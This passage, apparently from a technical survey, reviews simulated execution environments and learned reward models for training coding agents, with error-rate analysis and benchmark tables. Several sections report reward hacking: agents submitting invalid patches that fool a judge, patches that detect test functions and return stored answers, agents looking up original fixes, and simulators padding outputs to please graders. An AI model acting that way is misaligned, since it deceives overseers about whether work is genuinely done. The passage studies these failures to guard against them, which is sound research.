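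Simulation makes more repositories available. Sun and colleagues assembled 16,550 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building any of them. SWE-rebench, the most varied of the container-based datasets they list, has about 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories. But the transition model was trained only on projects that did build. Nobody can check its predictions for projects that don't build, and these may behave differently, for instance because they use unusual or outdated libraries.

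### The simulator sees the correct patch

The tasks come from issues that developers have already fixed, and Sun and colleagues put the developers' patch into the transition model's prompt. The patch is not shown to the agent, and it could not be given to the transition model in ordinary use.

In the appendix, the simulator's prompt instructs it to compare the agent's changes with the correct patch and, if the two are functionally equivalent, to give the output expected of a correct solution. The prompt also contains a short analysis of the bug and its fix, which GLM-4.6 wrote after reading the correct patch and the changes to the tests. The reward model gets the same material along with the tests. Sun and colleagues describe no version of either prompt without the patch, whether for producing training data, running the experiment with the fixed agent or choosing among finished patches.

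Predicting a test result is much easier when the simulator is given the correct patch. If that patch adds a check for an empty list and the agent has added the same check, written slightly differently, the simulator can predict a pass by matching the two patches, without working out what the code does. Self-RLEF withholds even the expected output from the simulator to make it trace the program.

The predicted output can also give the agent hints, because an error message written by a model that knows the fix may point to the cause more clearly than the real message would. The simulator may also wrongly report a failure when the agent's correct fix differs from the developers' patch.

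This design is reasonable for producing training data from old issues, since the correct patch is available and makes the simulation more accurate. It doesn't help with a new bug, which has no correct patch yet. The 60.2% therefore doesn't estimate what an agent could achieve in practice with simulated output. The loss would probably be larger than 8.2 points, but Sun and colleagues didn't test the simulator without the patch.

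### Simulating the files as well

The Qwen team at Alibaba, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), simulated the whole environment, including the files. One model, available with 35 or 397 billion parameters, covers seven kinds of environment: terminals, software engineering, web search, tool calls, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. It receives a description of the environment, all earlier actions and responses, and the agent's latest action. The paper doesn't list a correct patch among the inputs for software tasks.

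For a terminal, the description can list the operating system, installed packages, free disk space and current folder. It can also specify what should happen. In one example, the machine has only 2 gigabytes of free disk space. A large library must download normally and then fail while unpacking, and later commands must show that the disk is full.

Some predictions require exact calculation. When an agent asked for the size of a file it had displayed several turns earlier, the simulator counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, and correctly returned 53 bytes. Others require tracing a chain of causes. If Node.js is missing, a web server never starts, so a request to it returns nothing, and the program that should process the reply fails with a specific error.

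Training began with more than 10 million recorded interactions across the seven domains. The team then fine-tuned the simulator on about 7,100 examples with written reasoning and used reinforcement learning on about 92,000 more. During reinforcement learning, most of the reward came from a language model that compared each prediction with the real response. The simulator learned to exploit this judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team reduced the problem by checking some predictions with programs and requiring an exact match where the real output was fully determined.

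#### How close the predictions are

To evaluate simulators, the team built a benchmark of 2,170 real responses, 38% of them from terminals and software engineering. GPT-5.2 rates each prediction against the real response on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Computed results and file contents that the agent has already seen must match exactly. A plausible value is enough for details that a simulator cannot predict, such as a process number or the exact version of an installed program. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

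| Simulator | Terminal | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, before this training | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| The same model, after | 54.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before this training | 55.3 | 64.4 |
| The same model, after | 57.7 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 |

Training helped the smaller model most and brought it close to the best general models. Some of the skill carries over between domains. In a separate run, reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised the software-engineering rating from 52.0 to 63.5.

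A wrong test result in the proper format still earns points, so a rating of 68.5 doesn't mean that 68.5% of the predictions were right. The benchmark also supplies the real history before each prediction, so the simulator's earlier mistakes don't affect its later predictions.

When an agent opens a file from a real repository for the first time, the simulator can only generate a plausible guess at its contents, and a fix for invented code is useless to the project's developers. Simulated files can still give an agent practice at general skills, which is how the Qwen team used them.

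### Training an agent inside the simulation

The team trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulated environments and then tested them in real ones. The first experiment used 4,000 simulated scheduling, email, coding, file management and similar tasks in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. A 35B agent improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. The quality of the simulator clearly affected the results, since the scores were only 66.7 and 47.8 when Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, acted as the simulator.

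In the second experiment, agents practiced calling software tools. With ordinary simulation, the score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark changed little, from 32.4% to 31.5%, while the score on MCPMark rose from 21.5% to 24.6%. With detailed instructions for the simulator, the scores rose to 36.1% and 33.8%, respectively. These instructions made the simulator occasionally return errors or incomplete results, so the agent had to learn to recover. The score on MCPMark's GitHub tasks, which are the closest to software development, stayed at 17.4% throughout.

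Training in simulation beat training in a real environment in only one comparison, which was on web search. Two agents started from the same 35B model. One trained with a live search engine, and the other trained in fictional worlds whose facts the simulator kept consistent. Both were tested on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect facts from the real web into tables. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in fictional worlds reached an F1 score of 50.3 and the agent trained with live search reached 45.6, compared with 34.0 for the starting model. F1 combines the share of required entries that the agent finds with the share of its entries that are correct.

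The simulated search engine did better because the team designed its result snippets to show only part of an answer, so the agent had to open the pages. Over training, the number of pages opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0 in simulation and fell to 1.5 with the live search engine, whose snippets often gave enough information. The simulation also used fictional facts, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. A live search engine can't find answers to fictional questions, so the two agents must have trained on different questions, and this may explain part of the difference in results.

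None of this carries over directly to code. A search agent can learn to look things up even when the facts are invented. But a program's output follows from its code, so an agent that learns from wrong outputs may learn false rules about how programs behave. *Qwen-AgentWorld* does not compare real and simulated repositories as training environments.

The paper does report gains on coding benchmarks, but from a different kind of training. The team trained a 35B agent to predict the environment's responses, then tested it in real environments without further training. It gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 3.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.2 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The agent often writes down what it expects a command to do before running it, and the share of these predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one terminal task, it predicted that a mail server would reject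 an address before reading the setting the agent had planned to change, and it changed the right setting instead. The gains are measured against the same model before this training, so they don't show whether an equal amount of other reinforcement learning would have helped as much.

### Keeping track of the environment's state

The Qwen team found that when the initial state isn't described in enough detail, the simulation is less accurate and the agent gains less from training in it. Their evidence is the tool-calling experiment, in which ordinary simulation brought little benefit. The detailed instructions in that experiment also specified errors and responses for individual turns, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the initial state. For a repository, a full description of the initial state would have to include the code, the libraries and their versions, which make up most of what a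 container holds.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can update an environment's state even when given all of it. The benchmark has 400 single steps from 167 small tool environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. For each step, the model receives the full state, the tool call and the tool's code, and must predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The correct answers come from the real program.

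The seven models tested predicted the state correctly in at least 99% of cases when a call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% when it changed something. Accuracy fell from between 36% and 72% for a single change to at most 4% for five changes. It rose again somewhat for certain larger updates that repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Turning on reasoning made little difference, with scores between 19% and 25% on state-changing calls.

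These figures somewhat understate the models' ability, because the predicted state has to match exactly, including values no model can know, such as the time the program ran. Such values occur in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, a 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task reached only about 27% on state-changing calls.

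The agent often has no way to notice the error. In cases with three or more changes where the state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. For instance, a tool can output a confirmation that equipment was returned while the simulated record lacks the log entry that the real program would create.

Other errors were hallucinations. In one case, a tool had to store three wildlife observations made more than eleven days apart. One model rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, and three others rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. In another case, a model refused to mark a task as completed on the grounds that it already was, although the state in the prompt listed it as in progress. The models apparently relied on how such software usually works instead of the code they were given, much as the older models in *The Counterfeit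 Conundrum* predicted what a faulty program was meant to print instead of what it printed.

EnvSimBench supplies the true state at every step, so it doesn't measure how errors build up when a simulator carries its own version of the state forward. The specially trained 4-billion-parameter model got 80% of single changes right. At that accuracy, if errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability that the state is fully right after five changes would be roughly 0.8⁵, or 33%.

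SWE-World avoids much of this drift because the agent's edits go into real files. But its transition model returns only text and an exit code, so if a simulated script would have created a file or filled a database, that change never reaches the sandbox. The model's input, as Sun and colleagues describe it, also leaves out earlier commands, so later predictions can't account for their effects. The design therefore suits bugs that one script can reproduce better than work that sets up data in one step and uses it in the next.

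Even a perfect prediction of what the agent would see can miss damage elsewhere. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider changes that pass all of a repository's own tests but break other programs that depend on it. Running every dependent program after each change is impractical, so they trained a model on the results of real changes to predict which programs would break. On synthetic systems unseen in training, its F1 score was 0.571, compared with 0.431 for a method that marks everything connected to the change in a map of known dependencies. The trained model helped with connections missing from the map, but the simpler method was still better for those on the map.

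## Simulated test verdicts as the training reward

When an agent in SWE-World submits a patch, the reward model predicts whether the patch would pass the project's tests. Sun and colleagues used this verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, so wrong verdicts change the agent's weights. Self-RLEF avoids this risk by taking its rewards from real tests.

### How much of the signal survives

Suppose a predicted pass earns 1 and a predicted failure earns 0. Let t be the probability that the reward model accepts a correct patch, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a share p of the agent's patches is correct, the expected reward is

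$$E[\text{reward}] = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

Here p is the share of patches that are correct, and t and f are the shares of correct and wrong patches that the judge passes. With perfect tests, t is 1 and f is 0, so the average reward equals p. With an imperfect judge, raising p by 10 points raises the average reward by only 10 × (t − f) points. The constant f does no harm by itself, because training subtracts a baseline. If t equals f, the reward contains no information, and if t is below f, training favors wrong patches. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of noisy rewards, calls t − f J and concludes that while J is positive, noise mainly changes how long learning takes, not its final result.

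Sun and colleagues don't report f, but their figures imply it. They compared predicted verdicts with real test results on attempts at SWE-bench Verified. For the 72B reward model, accuracy was 0.770, precision (the share of accepted patches that are correct) was 0.780, and recall (the share of correct patches that it accepts, which is t) was 0.807. Let s be the share of correct patches in the set. The model accepts 0.807s correct patches and, given its precision, 0.807s × 0.22/0.78 = 0.228s wrong ones. It also rejects 0.193s correct patches. These two kinds of error must add up to 0.230, so

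$$s = \frac{0.230}{0.193 + 0.228} \approx 0.547, \qquad f = \frac{0.228\,s}{1-s} \approx 0.27, \qquad t - f \approx 0.53$$

The same steps give the values for the other reward models, two of which are general models with only a prompt.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (t) | f | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.836 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
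| Trained, 32B | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Trained, 72B | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

All four rows imply that about 55% of the patches were correct, so the figures are consistent. MiniMax-M2.1 identifies more of the correct patches than any other model but also accepts 44% of the wrong ones. The trained 72B model is hardly better than the prompted GLM-4.7.

A factor of 0.53 roughly halves the signal, while the randomness of the reward stays about the same. When the agent solves half its tasks, an equally precise update therefore needs about 3.5 times as many rollouts (1/0.53²). On tasks that it solves 10% of the time, the update needs closer to nine times as many, because most of the accepted patches are wrong.

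Simulated verdicts also cause a problem on tasks that the agent never solves. With real tests, every rollout on such a task fails and the algorithm makes no update. Sun and colleagues' training used four rollouts per task. With that group size, a reward model with f = 0.27 would give about 70% of these groups a mixture of passes and failures, and the agent would learn from the reward model's errors.

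If t and f are known, the trainer can replace the reward r with (r − f)/(t − f), which averages 1 for correct patches and 0 for wrong ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates from a small labeled set and uses them to correct the rewards. This restores the average but not the lost precision, because dividing by t − f = 0.53 also enlarges the noise.

### Why the errors don't stay random

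The calculation assumes that every wrong patch has the same chance of acceptance. In practice, the reward model is more likely to accept some wrong patches than others, and training makes those patches more common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

An invented example shows what this does. Half of an agent's patches are correct, and the reward model accepts 81% of them. Another 45% are ordinary failures, of which it accepts 20%. The last 5% are wrong in a way that happens to fool it, and it accepts 90% of these. Averaged over all wrong patches, f is 0.27, the same as for the 72B model. *Rate or Fate?* describes training as a kind of natural selection among types of answer. In its simplest form, the share x of type k changes at the rate

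$$\frac{dx_k}{ds} = x_k\,(a_k - \bar{a})$$

where s is training time, a is the acceptance rate of the type and ā is the average over all types. At first the ordinary failures die out, and the share of correct patches rises from 50% to about 84%. The deceptive patches, however, earn slightly more than the correct ones and gradually displace them. By the time training has lasted about four times as long as it took to reach the peak, the share of correct patches has fallen back to 50%, and it keeps falling. The average reward rises the whole time.

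An error rate measured before training can be accurate and still fail to predict how training ends, so the trainer has to keep checking the current agent's patches with real tests or another judge that the agent isn't trained to satisfy.

### SWE-World's training runs

SWE-World's reward model generates reasoning about the test outcome, then a test report, and finally a verdict of 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on 21,000 real test results, split evenly between passes and failures. For reinforcement learning they used the 32B version, which has a factor of 0.50. An accepted patch earned half the reward if the agent never formally submitted it.

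Training raised the 32B agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.0% to 55.0% (15 more tasks out of 500) and a 4B agent's from 25.6% to 30.0% (22 more). By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard errors are about 2.2 and 2.0 points, so the 32B agent's gain could be due to chance, while the 4B agent's is just large enough to be significant.

The smaller agent's gain is also more surprising. If the reward model's error rates were the same on the training tasks, and the agent solved about a quarter of them, roughly half of the rewarded patches were wrong. Evidently, a very noisy reward can still help, at least over a training run of this length.

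Sun and colleagues did not train a matching agent on real test results, so it's unknown how much the simulated reward reduced the agent's performance. They could have trained one, because all the tasks in these runs came from three public datasets that include containers. Because these tasks can all be built, the runs don't show whether the method works on projects that nobody can build, where it would be most useful.

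#### The run that collapsed

In a second run, the reward model gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about step 20, the agent's trajectories became much shorter. Sun and colleagues found that the agent had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the reward model wrongly marked as correct.

Versions of the reward model trained on 4,000 examples had an accuracy of 0.578 without reasoning and 0.712 with it. When half the patches are correct, t − f equals twice the accuracy minus 1, or about 0.16 and 0.42. If errors were independent, a factor of 0.16 would make learning very slow, but the agent would still improve. Instead it collapsed, as one would expect if it had found a type of wrong patch that the reward model accepts more often than correct ones.

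Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more here than for the transition model because an agent can work around a slightly wrong command output, while a single misjudged test can reverse a verdict.

### Selecting one of eight patches

The reward model can also choose among finished patches, which changes no weights. For each task, the trained 32B agent made eight attempts, the 32B reward model judged each patch three times, and the patch with the highest average verdict became the submission. This raised the score from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier judges, from the R2E-Gym and OpenHands projects, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. (The three judgments probably added little, because Sun and colleagues list a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time.)

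The gain of 13.2 points is much larger than the gain from reinforcement learning, and far too large to be chance. But the comparison with the earlier judges is unfair, because SWE-World's judge had the developers' patch, an analysis based on it and the tests. The 68.2% is evidence that a model can recognize a correct fix when it has the answer. It is not an estimate of what selection could achieve in ordinary use, because most of this help is unavailable for a new bug.

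### SWE-RM: a judge without the answer

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a judge that sees neither the tests nor the correct patch. It reads the agent's whole trajectory and final patch, then answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the issue. It predicts the verdict directly, without simulating a test report. The score is the probability of YES relative to NO:

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

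where ℓ is the log probability of each answer. The judge is a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token.

Its training still depended on running code. Several agents, including two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, produced more than 400,000 trajectories on tasks from four public datasets, and each trajectory was labeled by whether it passed real tests. About 100,000 were usable. The team dropped tasks that no agent had solved, since their tests or descriptions were often faulty. Training worked best with two passing trajectories for every failing one.

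With 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, selection by the judge raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score by 10.4 points to 62.0% and Qwen3-Coder-Max's by 7.6 points to 74.6%. A selector that ran model-written tests reached 54.6% and 67.6%, respectively. These results are a better guide than SWE-World's to how much selection can help with a new bug.

#### Two judges that select equally well

Early in the project, Shum and colleagues compared two judges that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 points for judge A and 4.5 for judge B. The agent trained with A's scores as the reward improved smoothly, while training on B's scores became unstable and collapsed.

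Selection depends only on which patch scores highest. Suppose two judges both give a correct patch 0.9, but the first gives two wrong patches 0.2 and 0.1, while the second gives them just under 0.9 and 0.1. Both select the correct patch, but in reinforcement learning the second judge would reward a wrong patch almost as much as the correct one. Shum and colleagues therefore add two measures that take every patch into account.

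The first is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. At an AUC of 0.78, the wrong trajectory scores higher in 22% of such pairs, and each of these pairs pushes the agent toward the wrong trajectory. Judge A's AUC was 0.095 higher than Judge B's.

The second is calibration, which means that about 70% of the trajectories with a score of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Shum and colleagues sort the scores into ten bins and compute the expected calibration error,

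$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where n is the number of trajectories, acc is the share of correct trajectories in bin B_m, and conf is their average score. Judge A's error was about a third of B's. A miscalibrated judge gives rewards of the wrong size. If trajectories with a score of 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, the agent learns to value them too highly.

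They also argue mathematically that a calibrated judge adds no systematic bias to the updates, but this isn't true in general. If half of the patches are correct, a judge that gives every patch 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet the agent learns nothing from its scores. A judge whose scores are all 0.1 too high is miscalibrated, but subtracting the group's average removes the error. Calibration matters when the error differs between attempts at the same task, for instance if longer trajectories get inflated scores. It also matters when the score is added to a real test result, because the size of the score then determines how much it counts.

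The experiments don't separate calibration from ranking, since judge B was worse at both. Both judges learned from 20,000 examples, but A's came from more agents and datasets, which probably helped it judge unfamiliar attempts. A judge trained on only 500 examples had seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000. Some judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples made worse selections as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong patch with a very high score. Reinforcement learning also favors wrong patches that score highly, but much more strongly than selection does.

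A yes-or-no judge also has an AUC, equal to (1 + t − f)/2, which is 0.77 for SWE-World's 72B model. SWE-RM scored about the same, between 0.75 and 0.78 on the attempts of three agents, without seeing the correct patch or the tests. The comparison is imperfect because the two models judged different attempts and a yes-or-no verdict discards the judge's degree of confidence.

#### Learned, executed and mixed rewards

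Shum and colleagues then trained the same fine-tuned Qwen3 agent with several rewards, using 16 rollouts per task. The mixed reward adds the judge's score to the real test result:

| Outcome | Mixed reward |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 1 + score |
| The agent finishes, but the patch fails | score |
| The agent does not finish | score − 0.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent scored 54.8% when trained with the mixed reward and 51.8% with the executed reward alone. With the learned reward alone, it improved quickly at first but ended up weaker, probably because nothing corrected the judge's mistakes. The next table gives percentage scores on four other benchmarks. The last row uses a judge trained on only 5,000 examples, which selected about as well but had a lower AUC and worse calibration.

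| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Executed only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

This is the most direct comparison so far between learned rewards and rewards from running tests for repository work. On all four benchmarks, scores with the learned reward were within 1.3 points of those with real tests. With the weaker judge, they were 8 to 15 points lower than with real tests. A learned reward can therefore work about as well as tests, but comparing the judges only on selection would not have shown which one would fail.

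The mixed reward leads by 15 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which could be chance, but it also comes first in every column of the table. One reason it may help is that tests alone give every passing patch the same reward. With only that signal, the agent learns nothing when all 16 rollouts pass or all fail, whereas the judge's score still ranks them.

A mixed reward also limits what an agent can gain by fooling the judge. In SWE-RM's version, a failing patch with a perfect score can earn at most the same reward as a passing patch that scores 0. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) leaves a gap between the two. With its setting γ at 0.7, for example, failing attempts earn at most 0.3 and passing ones at least 0.7, and a learned score of how well the agent worked determines the order within each class.

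### Real tests accept wrong patches too

Real tests, the standard of correctness so far, can also give wrong verdicts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models write patches meant to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug, then compared each passing patch with the developers' fix on further inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. One patch changed the program's behavior only when it detected that particular test functions were running.

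Both attackers could read the first 30 lines of the correct patch, which an agent in training cannot. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the correct one is also not always wrong. Even with the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's patches behaved differently on an input described in the issue for only 21.8% of the tasks. The rates measure what the tests permit rather than how often an agent exploits it.

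Rajan examined successful trajectories that others had used to train an agent. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches that differed from the reference fix to be wrong. One patch detected the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. In a newer dataset from Nvidia, the share judged wrong was 2.3%.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that did so.

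#### What happens under training

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment how an exact but incomplete checker can cause reward hacking. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must state a rule that tells them apart, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, just as a program can pass its public tests by hard-coding the expected outputs.

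Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model were trained for about 500 steps. One used this checker, and the other used a stricter one that renames the trains before applying the rule, so a rule that only lists train names fails. With the lenient checker, the lenient and strict measures of success rose together until about step 250. The lenient reward then kept rising while the strict measure leveled off, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. With the strict checker, there was almost no gap. The task is logic, not programming, and each condition had one run, but the curves resemble those of the invented example with deceptive patches.

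The Qwen team describes the same divergence in software agents in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Agents trained on real test results learned to look up the original fix online, for instance by searching for the project's later changes. The team therefore trained another agent with a monitor that reviewed each trajectory and penalized such behavior, and it updated the monitor as new tricks appeared. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

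| Share of tasks | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Passed in total | 77.8% | 65.7% |

The first agent's pass rate is 12 points higher, but more than half of its passes involved a shortcut. The improvement from the monitor is harder to judge, because the monitor also determines which passes count as clean, and the second agent may use shortcuts that the monitor misses.

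Many of these patches may well fix the bug, since they copy the developers' work. The test results are then correct, but the agent learns to search for answers instead of debugging. Simulated verdicts would not prevent this either.

The same paper also describes agents gaming a judge that doesn't run the code. For web pages, the team first used judges that relied on source code and fixed screenshots. The agents learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. When the judge operated the page in a real browser instead, code length stayed stable and the agents did better on test tasks.

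### Comparing the two kinds of error

Simulated verdicts are wrong more often than real test verdicts, even before a model learns to game them. About 22% of the patches that SWE-World's 72B reward model accepted failed the real tests, while Rajan found that 2% to 7% were wrong in data filtered by real tests. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. The 22% also leaves out any wrong patches that passed the tests, which would raise the error rate further.

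During training, real tests at least require a program to run and produce the right results on the tested inputs. Simulated verdicts don't guarantee even that, and SWE-World's collapsed agent earned rewards for invalid submissions. But a real test suite with a gap rewards the same wrong patch every time, so an agent that finds the gap is consistently rewarded for exploiting it.

Gaps in tests are easier to fix than mistakes in a reward model. Once someone finds a wrong patch that passes, they can write a new test and run it on both the wrong patch and the correct one. Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. Correcting a reward model requires new labeled examples and more training, and there is no equally direct way to check that the mistake is gone.

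Execution was essential even for this repair work. Rajan also asked a model to predict whether each new test would pass on the correct patch and fail on the wrong one. Execution could check 61 of the model's positive verdicts, and 30 of those were false. During training, agents discover patches designed to pass tests, so a judge's average accuracy on ordinary patches may overstate its reliability on these.

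It is still uncertain how much harm either kind of wrong reward does. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on MBPP's short exercises in which training with leaky tests changed the score on unseen problems by only 0.20 points. SWE-World's agents improved even though their judge accepted about 27% of wrong patches. The outcome can also be much worse, as it was for the runs that collapsed and the agents that took shortcuts, and the average error rate did not predict which would happen.

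The errors can also accumulate, because SWE-World's reward model and SWE-RM both learned from real test results. A judge that perfectly imitates the tests accepts every wrong patch they accept. Shum and colleagues hope that with enough varied examples, a judge can learn what a correct fix looks like and disagree with a faulty test. That is possible, but they measured their judge only against test results, so any such disagreement counted as an error. Running the judge on wrong patches that pass the tests, like those Rajan collected, would show whether it catches them.

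## Using predictions together with real execution

A developer who can run code can use both predicted and real results. They can use a predictor to pick which programs to run, so that a wrong prediction wastes a test run but is never used as a test result. During training, a model can also learn to predict the actual output of its commands.

### Choosing which revision to run

*RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng et al., 2026) uses a predictor to choose among repairs. The coder is ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, which was trained with CURE, a method for training one model to write both programs and tests. In each of up to three rounds, the coder proposes four revisions of the current program. W1, a second model with 3 billion parameters, reads each revision with each test and gives a probability for each of five classes of execution result. Like CodeRL's critic, it predicts a category rather than the program's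 output. The system ranks the revisions by combining these probabilities, runs only the top one, and gives the coder the real result.

In Self-RLEF, a wrongly predicted test failure can lead the model to rewrite a working program. Here the coder receives only real feedback, so a bad ranking just means that the round tests a worse revision than it could have.

Cui and colleagues tried four ways of picking the revision on 200 CodeContests problems. They ran each method with three random seeds, for 600 attempts per method, and judged success by the hidden tests.

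| Choice of revision | Solved | Test-suite runs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0% | 3.72 |
| Static verifier | 26.3% | 3.72 |
| W1, fixed | 29.2% | 3.71 |
| W1, updated from real results | 31.2% | 3.72 |

The coder and the number of proposals were the same throughout, so choosing a proposal at random shows what the coder achieves with real feedback alone. The static verifier, which is the same size as W1, controls for the effect of adding a second model. The comparison shows that W1 is the better judge, but the reason is unclear because Cui and colleagues don't describe how the verifier's training differs from W1's.

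They measured the quality of the predictions in two ways. W1 ranked candidates correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the static verifier. Its Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from what happened, was 0.358 compared with 0.488. In the standard definition, the score for one prediction is

$$B = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (p_k - o_k)^2$$

where p is the probability given to class k, and o is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving every class 20% scores 0.80.

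Choosing revisions with the static verifier solved only two more of the 600 attempts than choosing at random, even though the verifier's rankings were right about two thirds of the time. A ranking can help only when the four revisions differ in quality, and on hard problems a 7B coding model probably often writes four wrong ones.

W1's advantage over the static verifier was 2.83 points, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 5.50, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Updating W1 gained another 2.0 points, or 12 attempts, but the paper gives no interval for this gain. If the uncertainty is similar, the second gain could easily be due to chance. The paper pools the three seeds without reporting separate scores, so we can't tell how much the results varied between seeds.

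The same kind of selection solved 46.37% of 1,000 introductory APPS problems and 33.05% of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. It beat both controls on each benchmark, but Cui and colleagues show the controls' scores only in a chart. Both percentages are again averages over three seeds with no measure of spread.

Each test run also pairs a prediction with a real outcome, which the system can use to update W1, but it gets these pairs only for the revisions it runs. If W1 overestimates some kind of faulty revision, the system runs it, and the failed test can be used to correct W1. The system never runs the correct revisions that W1 underestimates, so those errors go uncorrected. The general framework allows a rule that favors uncertain candidates, which would expose some of these mistakes, but the code experiment ranked revisions only by their predicted results.

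Running all four revisions in every round would be a useful further control, because it would show how much of the possible gain W1 captures. This would be easy for contest programs, since each run takes seconds at most.

### Real output as something to predict

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) keep every real run and try to learn more from it. They train terminal agents, which solve tasks by typing shell commands in a container. Standard reinforcement learning excludes the terminal's output from the update, which wastes a lot of information. With Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of rollouts solved the task, so the agent learned little from the reward alone.

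ECHO adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{env}}, \qquad L_{\text{env}} = -\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{t \in O'} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

O is the set of token positions in the environment's replies, and O′ is the part that contains real terminal output. The second term is small when the model gave high probability to what the terminal printed. Suppose an agent runs the largest-number program that starts from 0 on the input `-4 -1`, and the terminal prints `0`. If the model gave most of the probability to `-1`, this term is large, and the update makes `0` more probable in that context, whether or not the agent later solves the task.

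ECHO requires no additional rollouts. The model already computes a probability for every token in the transcript, so ECHO only includes more of those tokens in the loss. Shrivastava and colleagues excluded the fixed warnings that follow a badly formatted command from the loss, because the model memorized them within about 60 steps.

The weight λ has to stay small, and it was 0.05 in the experiments. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse, with the agent producing rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

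They trained three models for 500 steps on 8,770 tasks, with and without the extra term. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt. "Similar tasks" are 100 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks.

| Starting model | Similar tasks, GRPO | Similar tasks, ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GRPO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
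| Qwen3-8B, after expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

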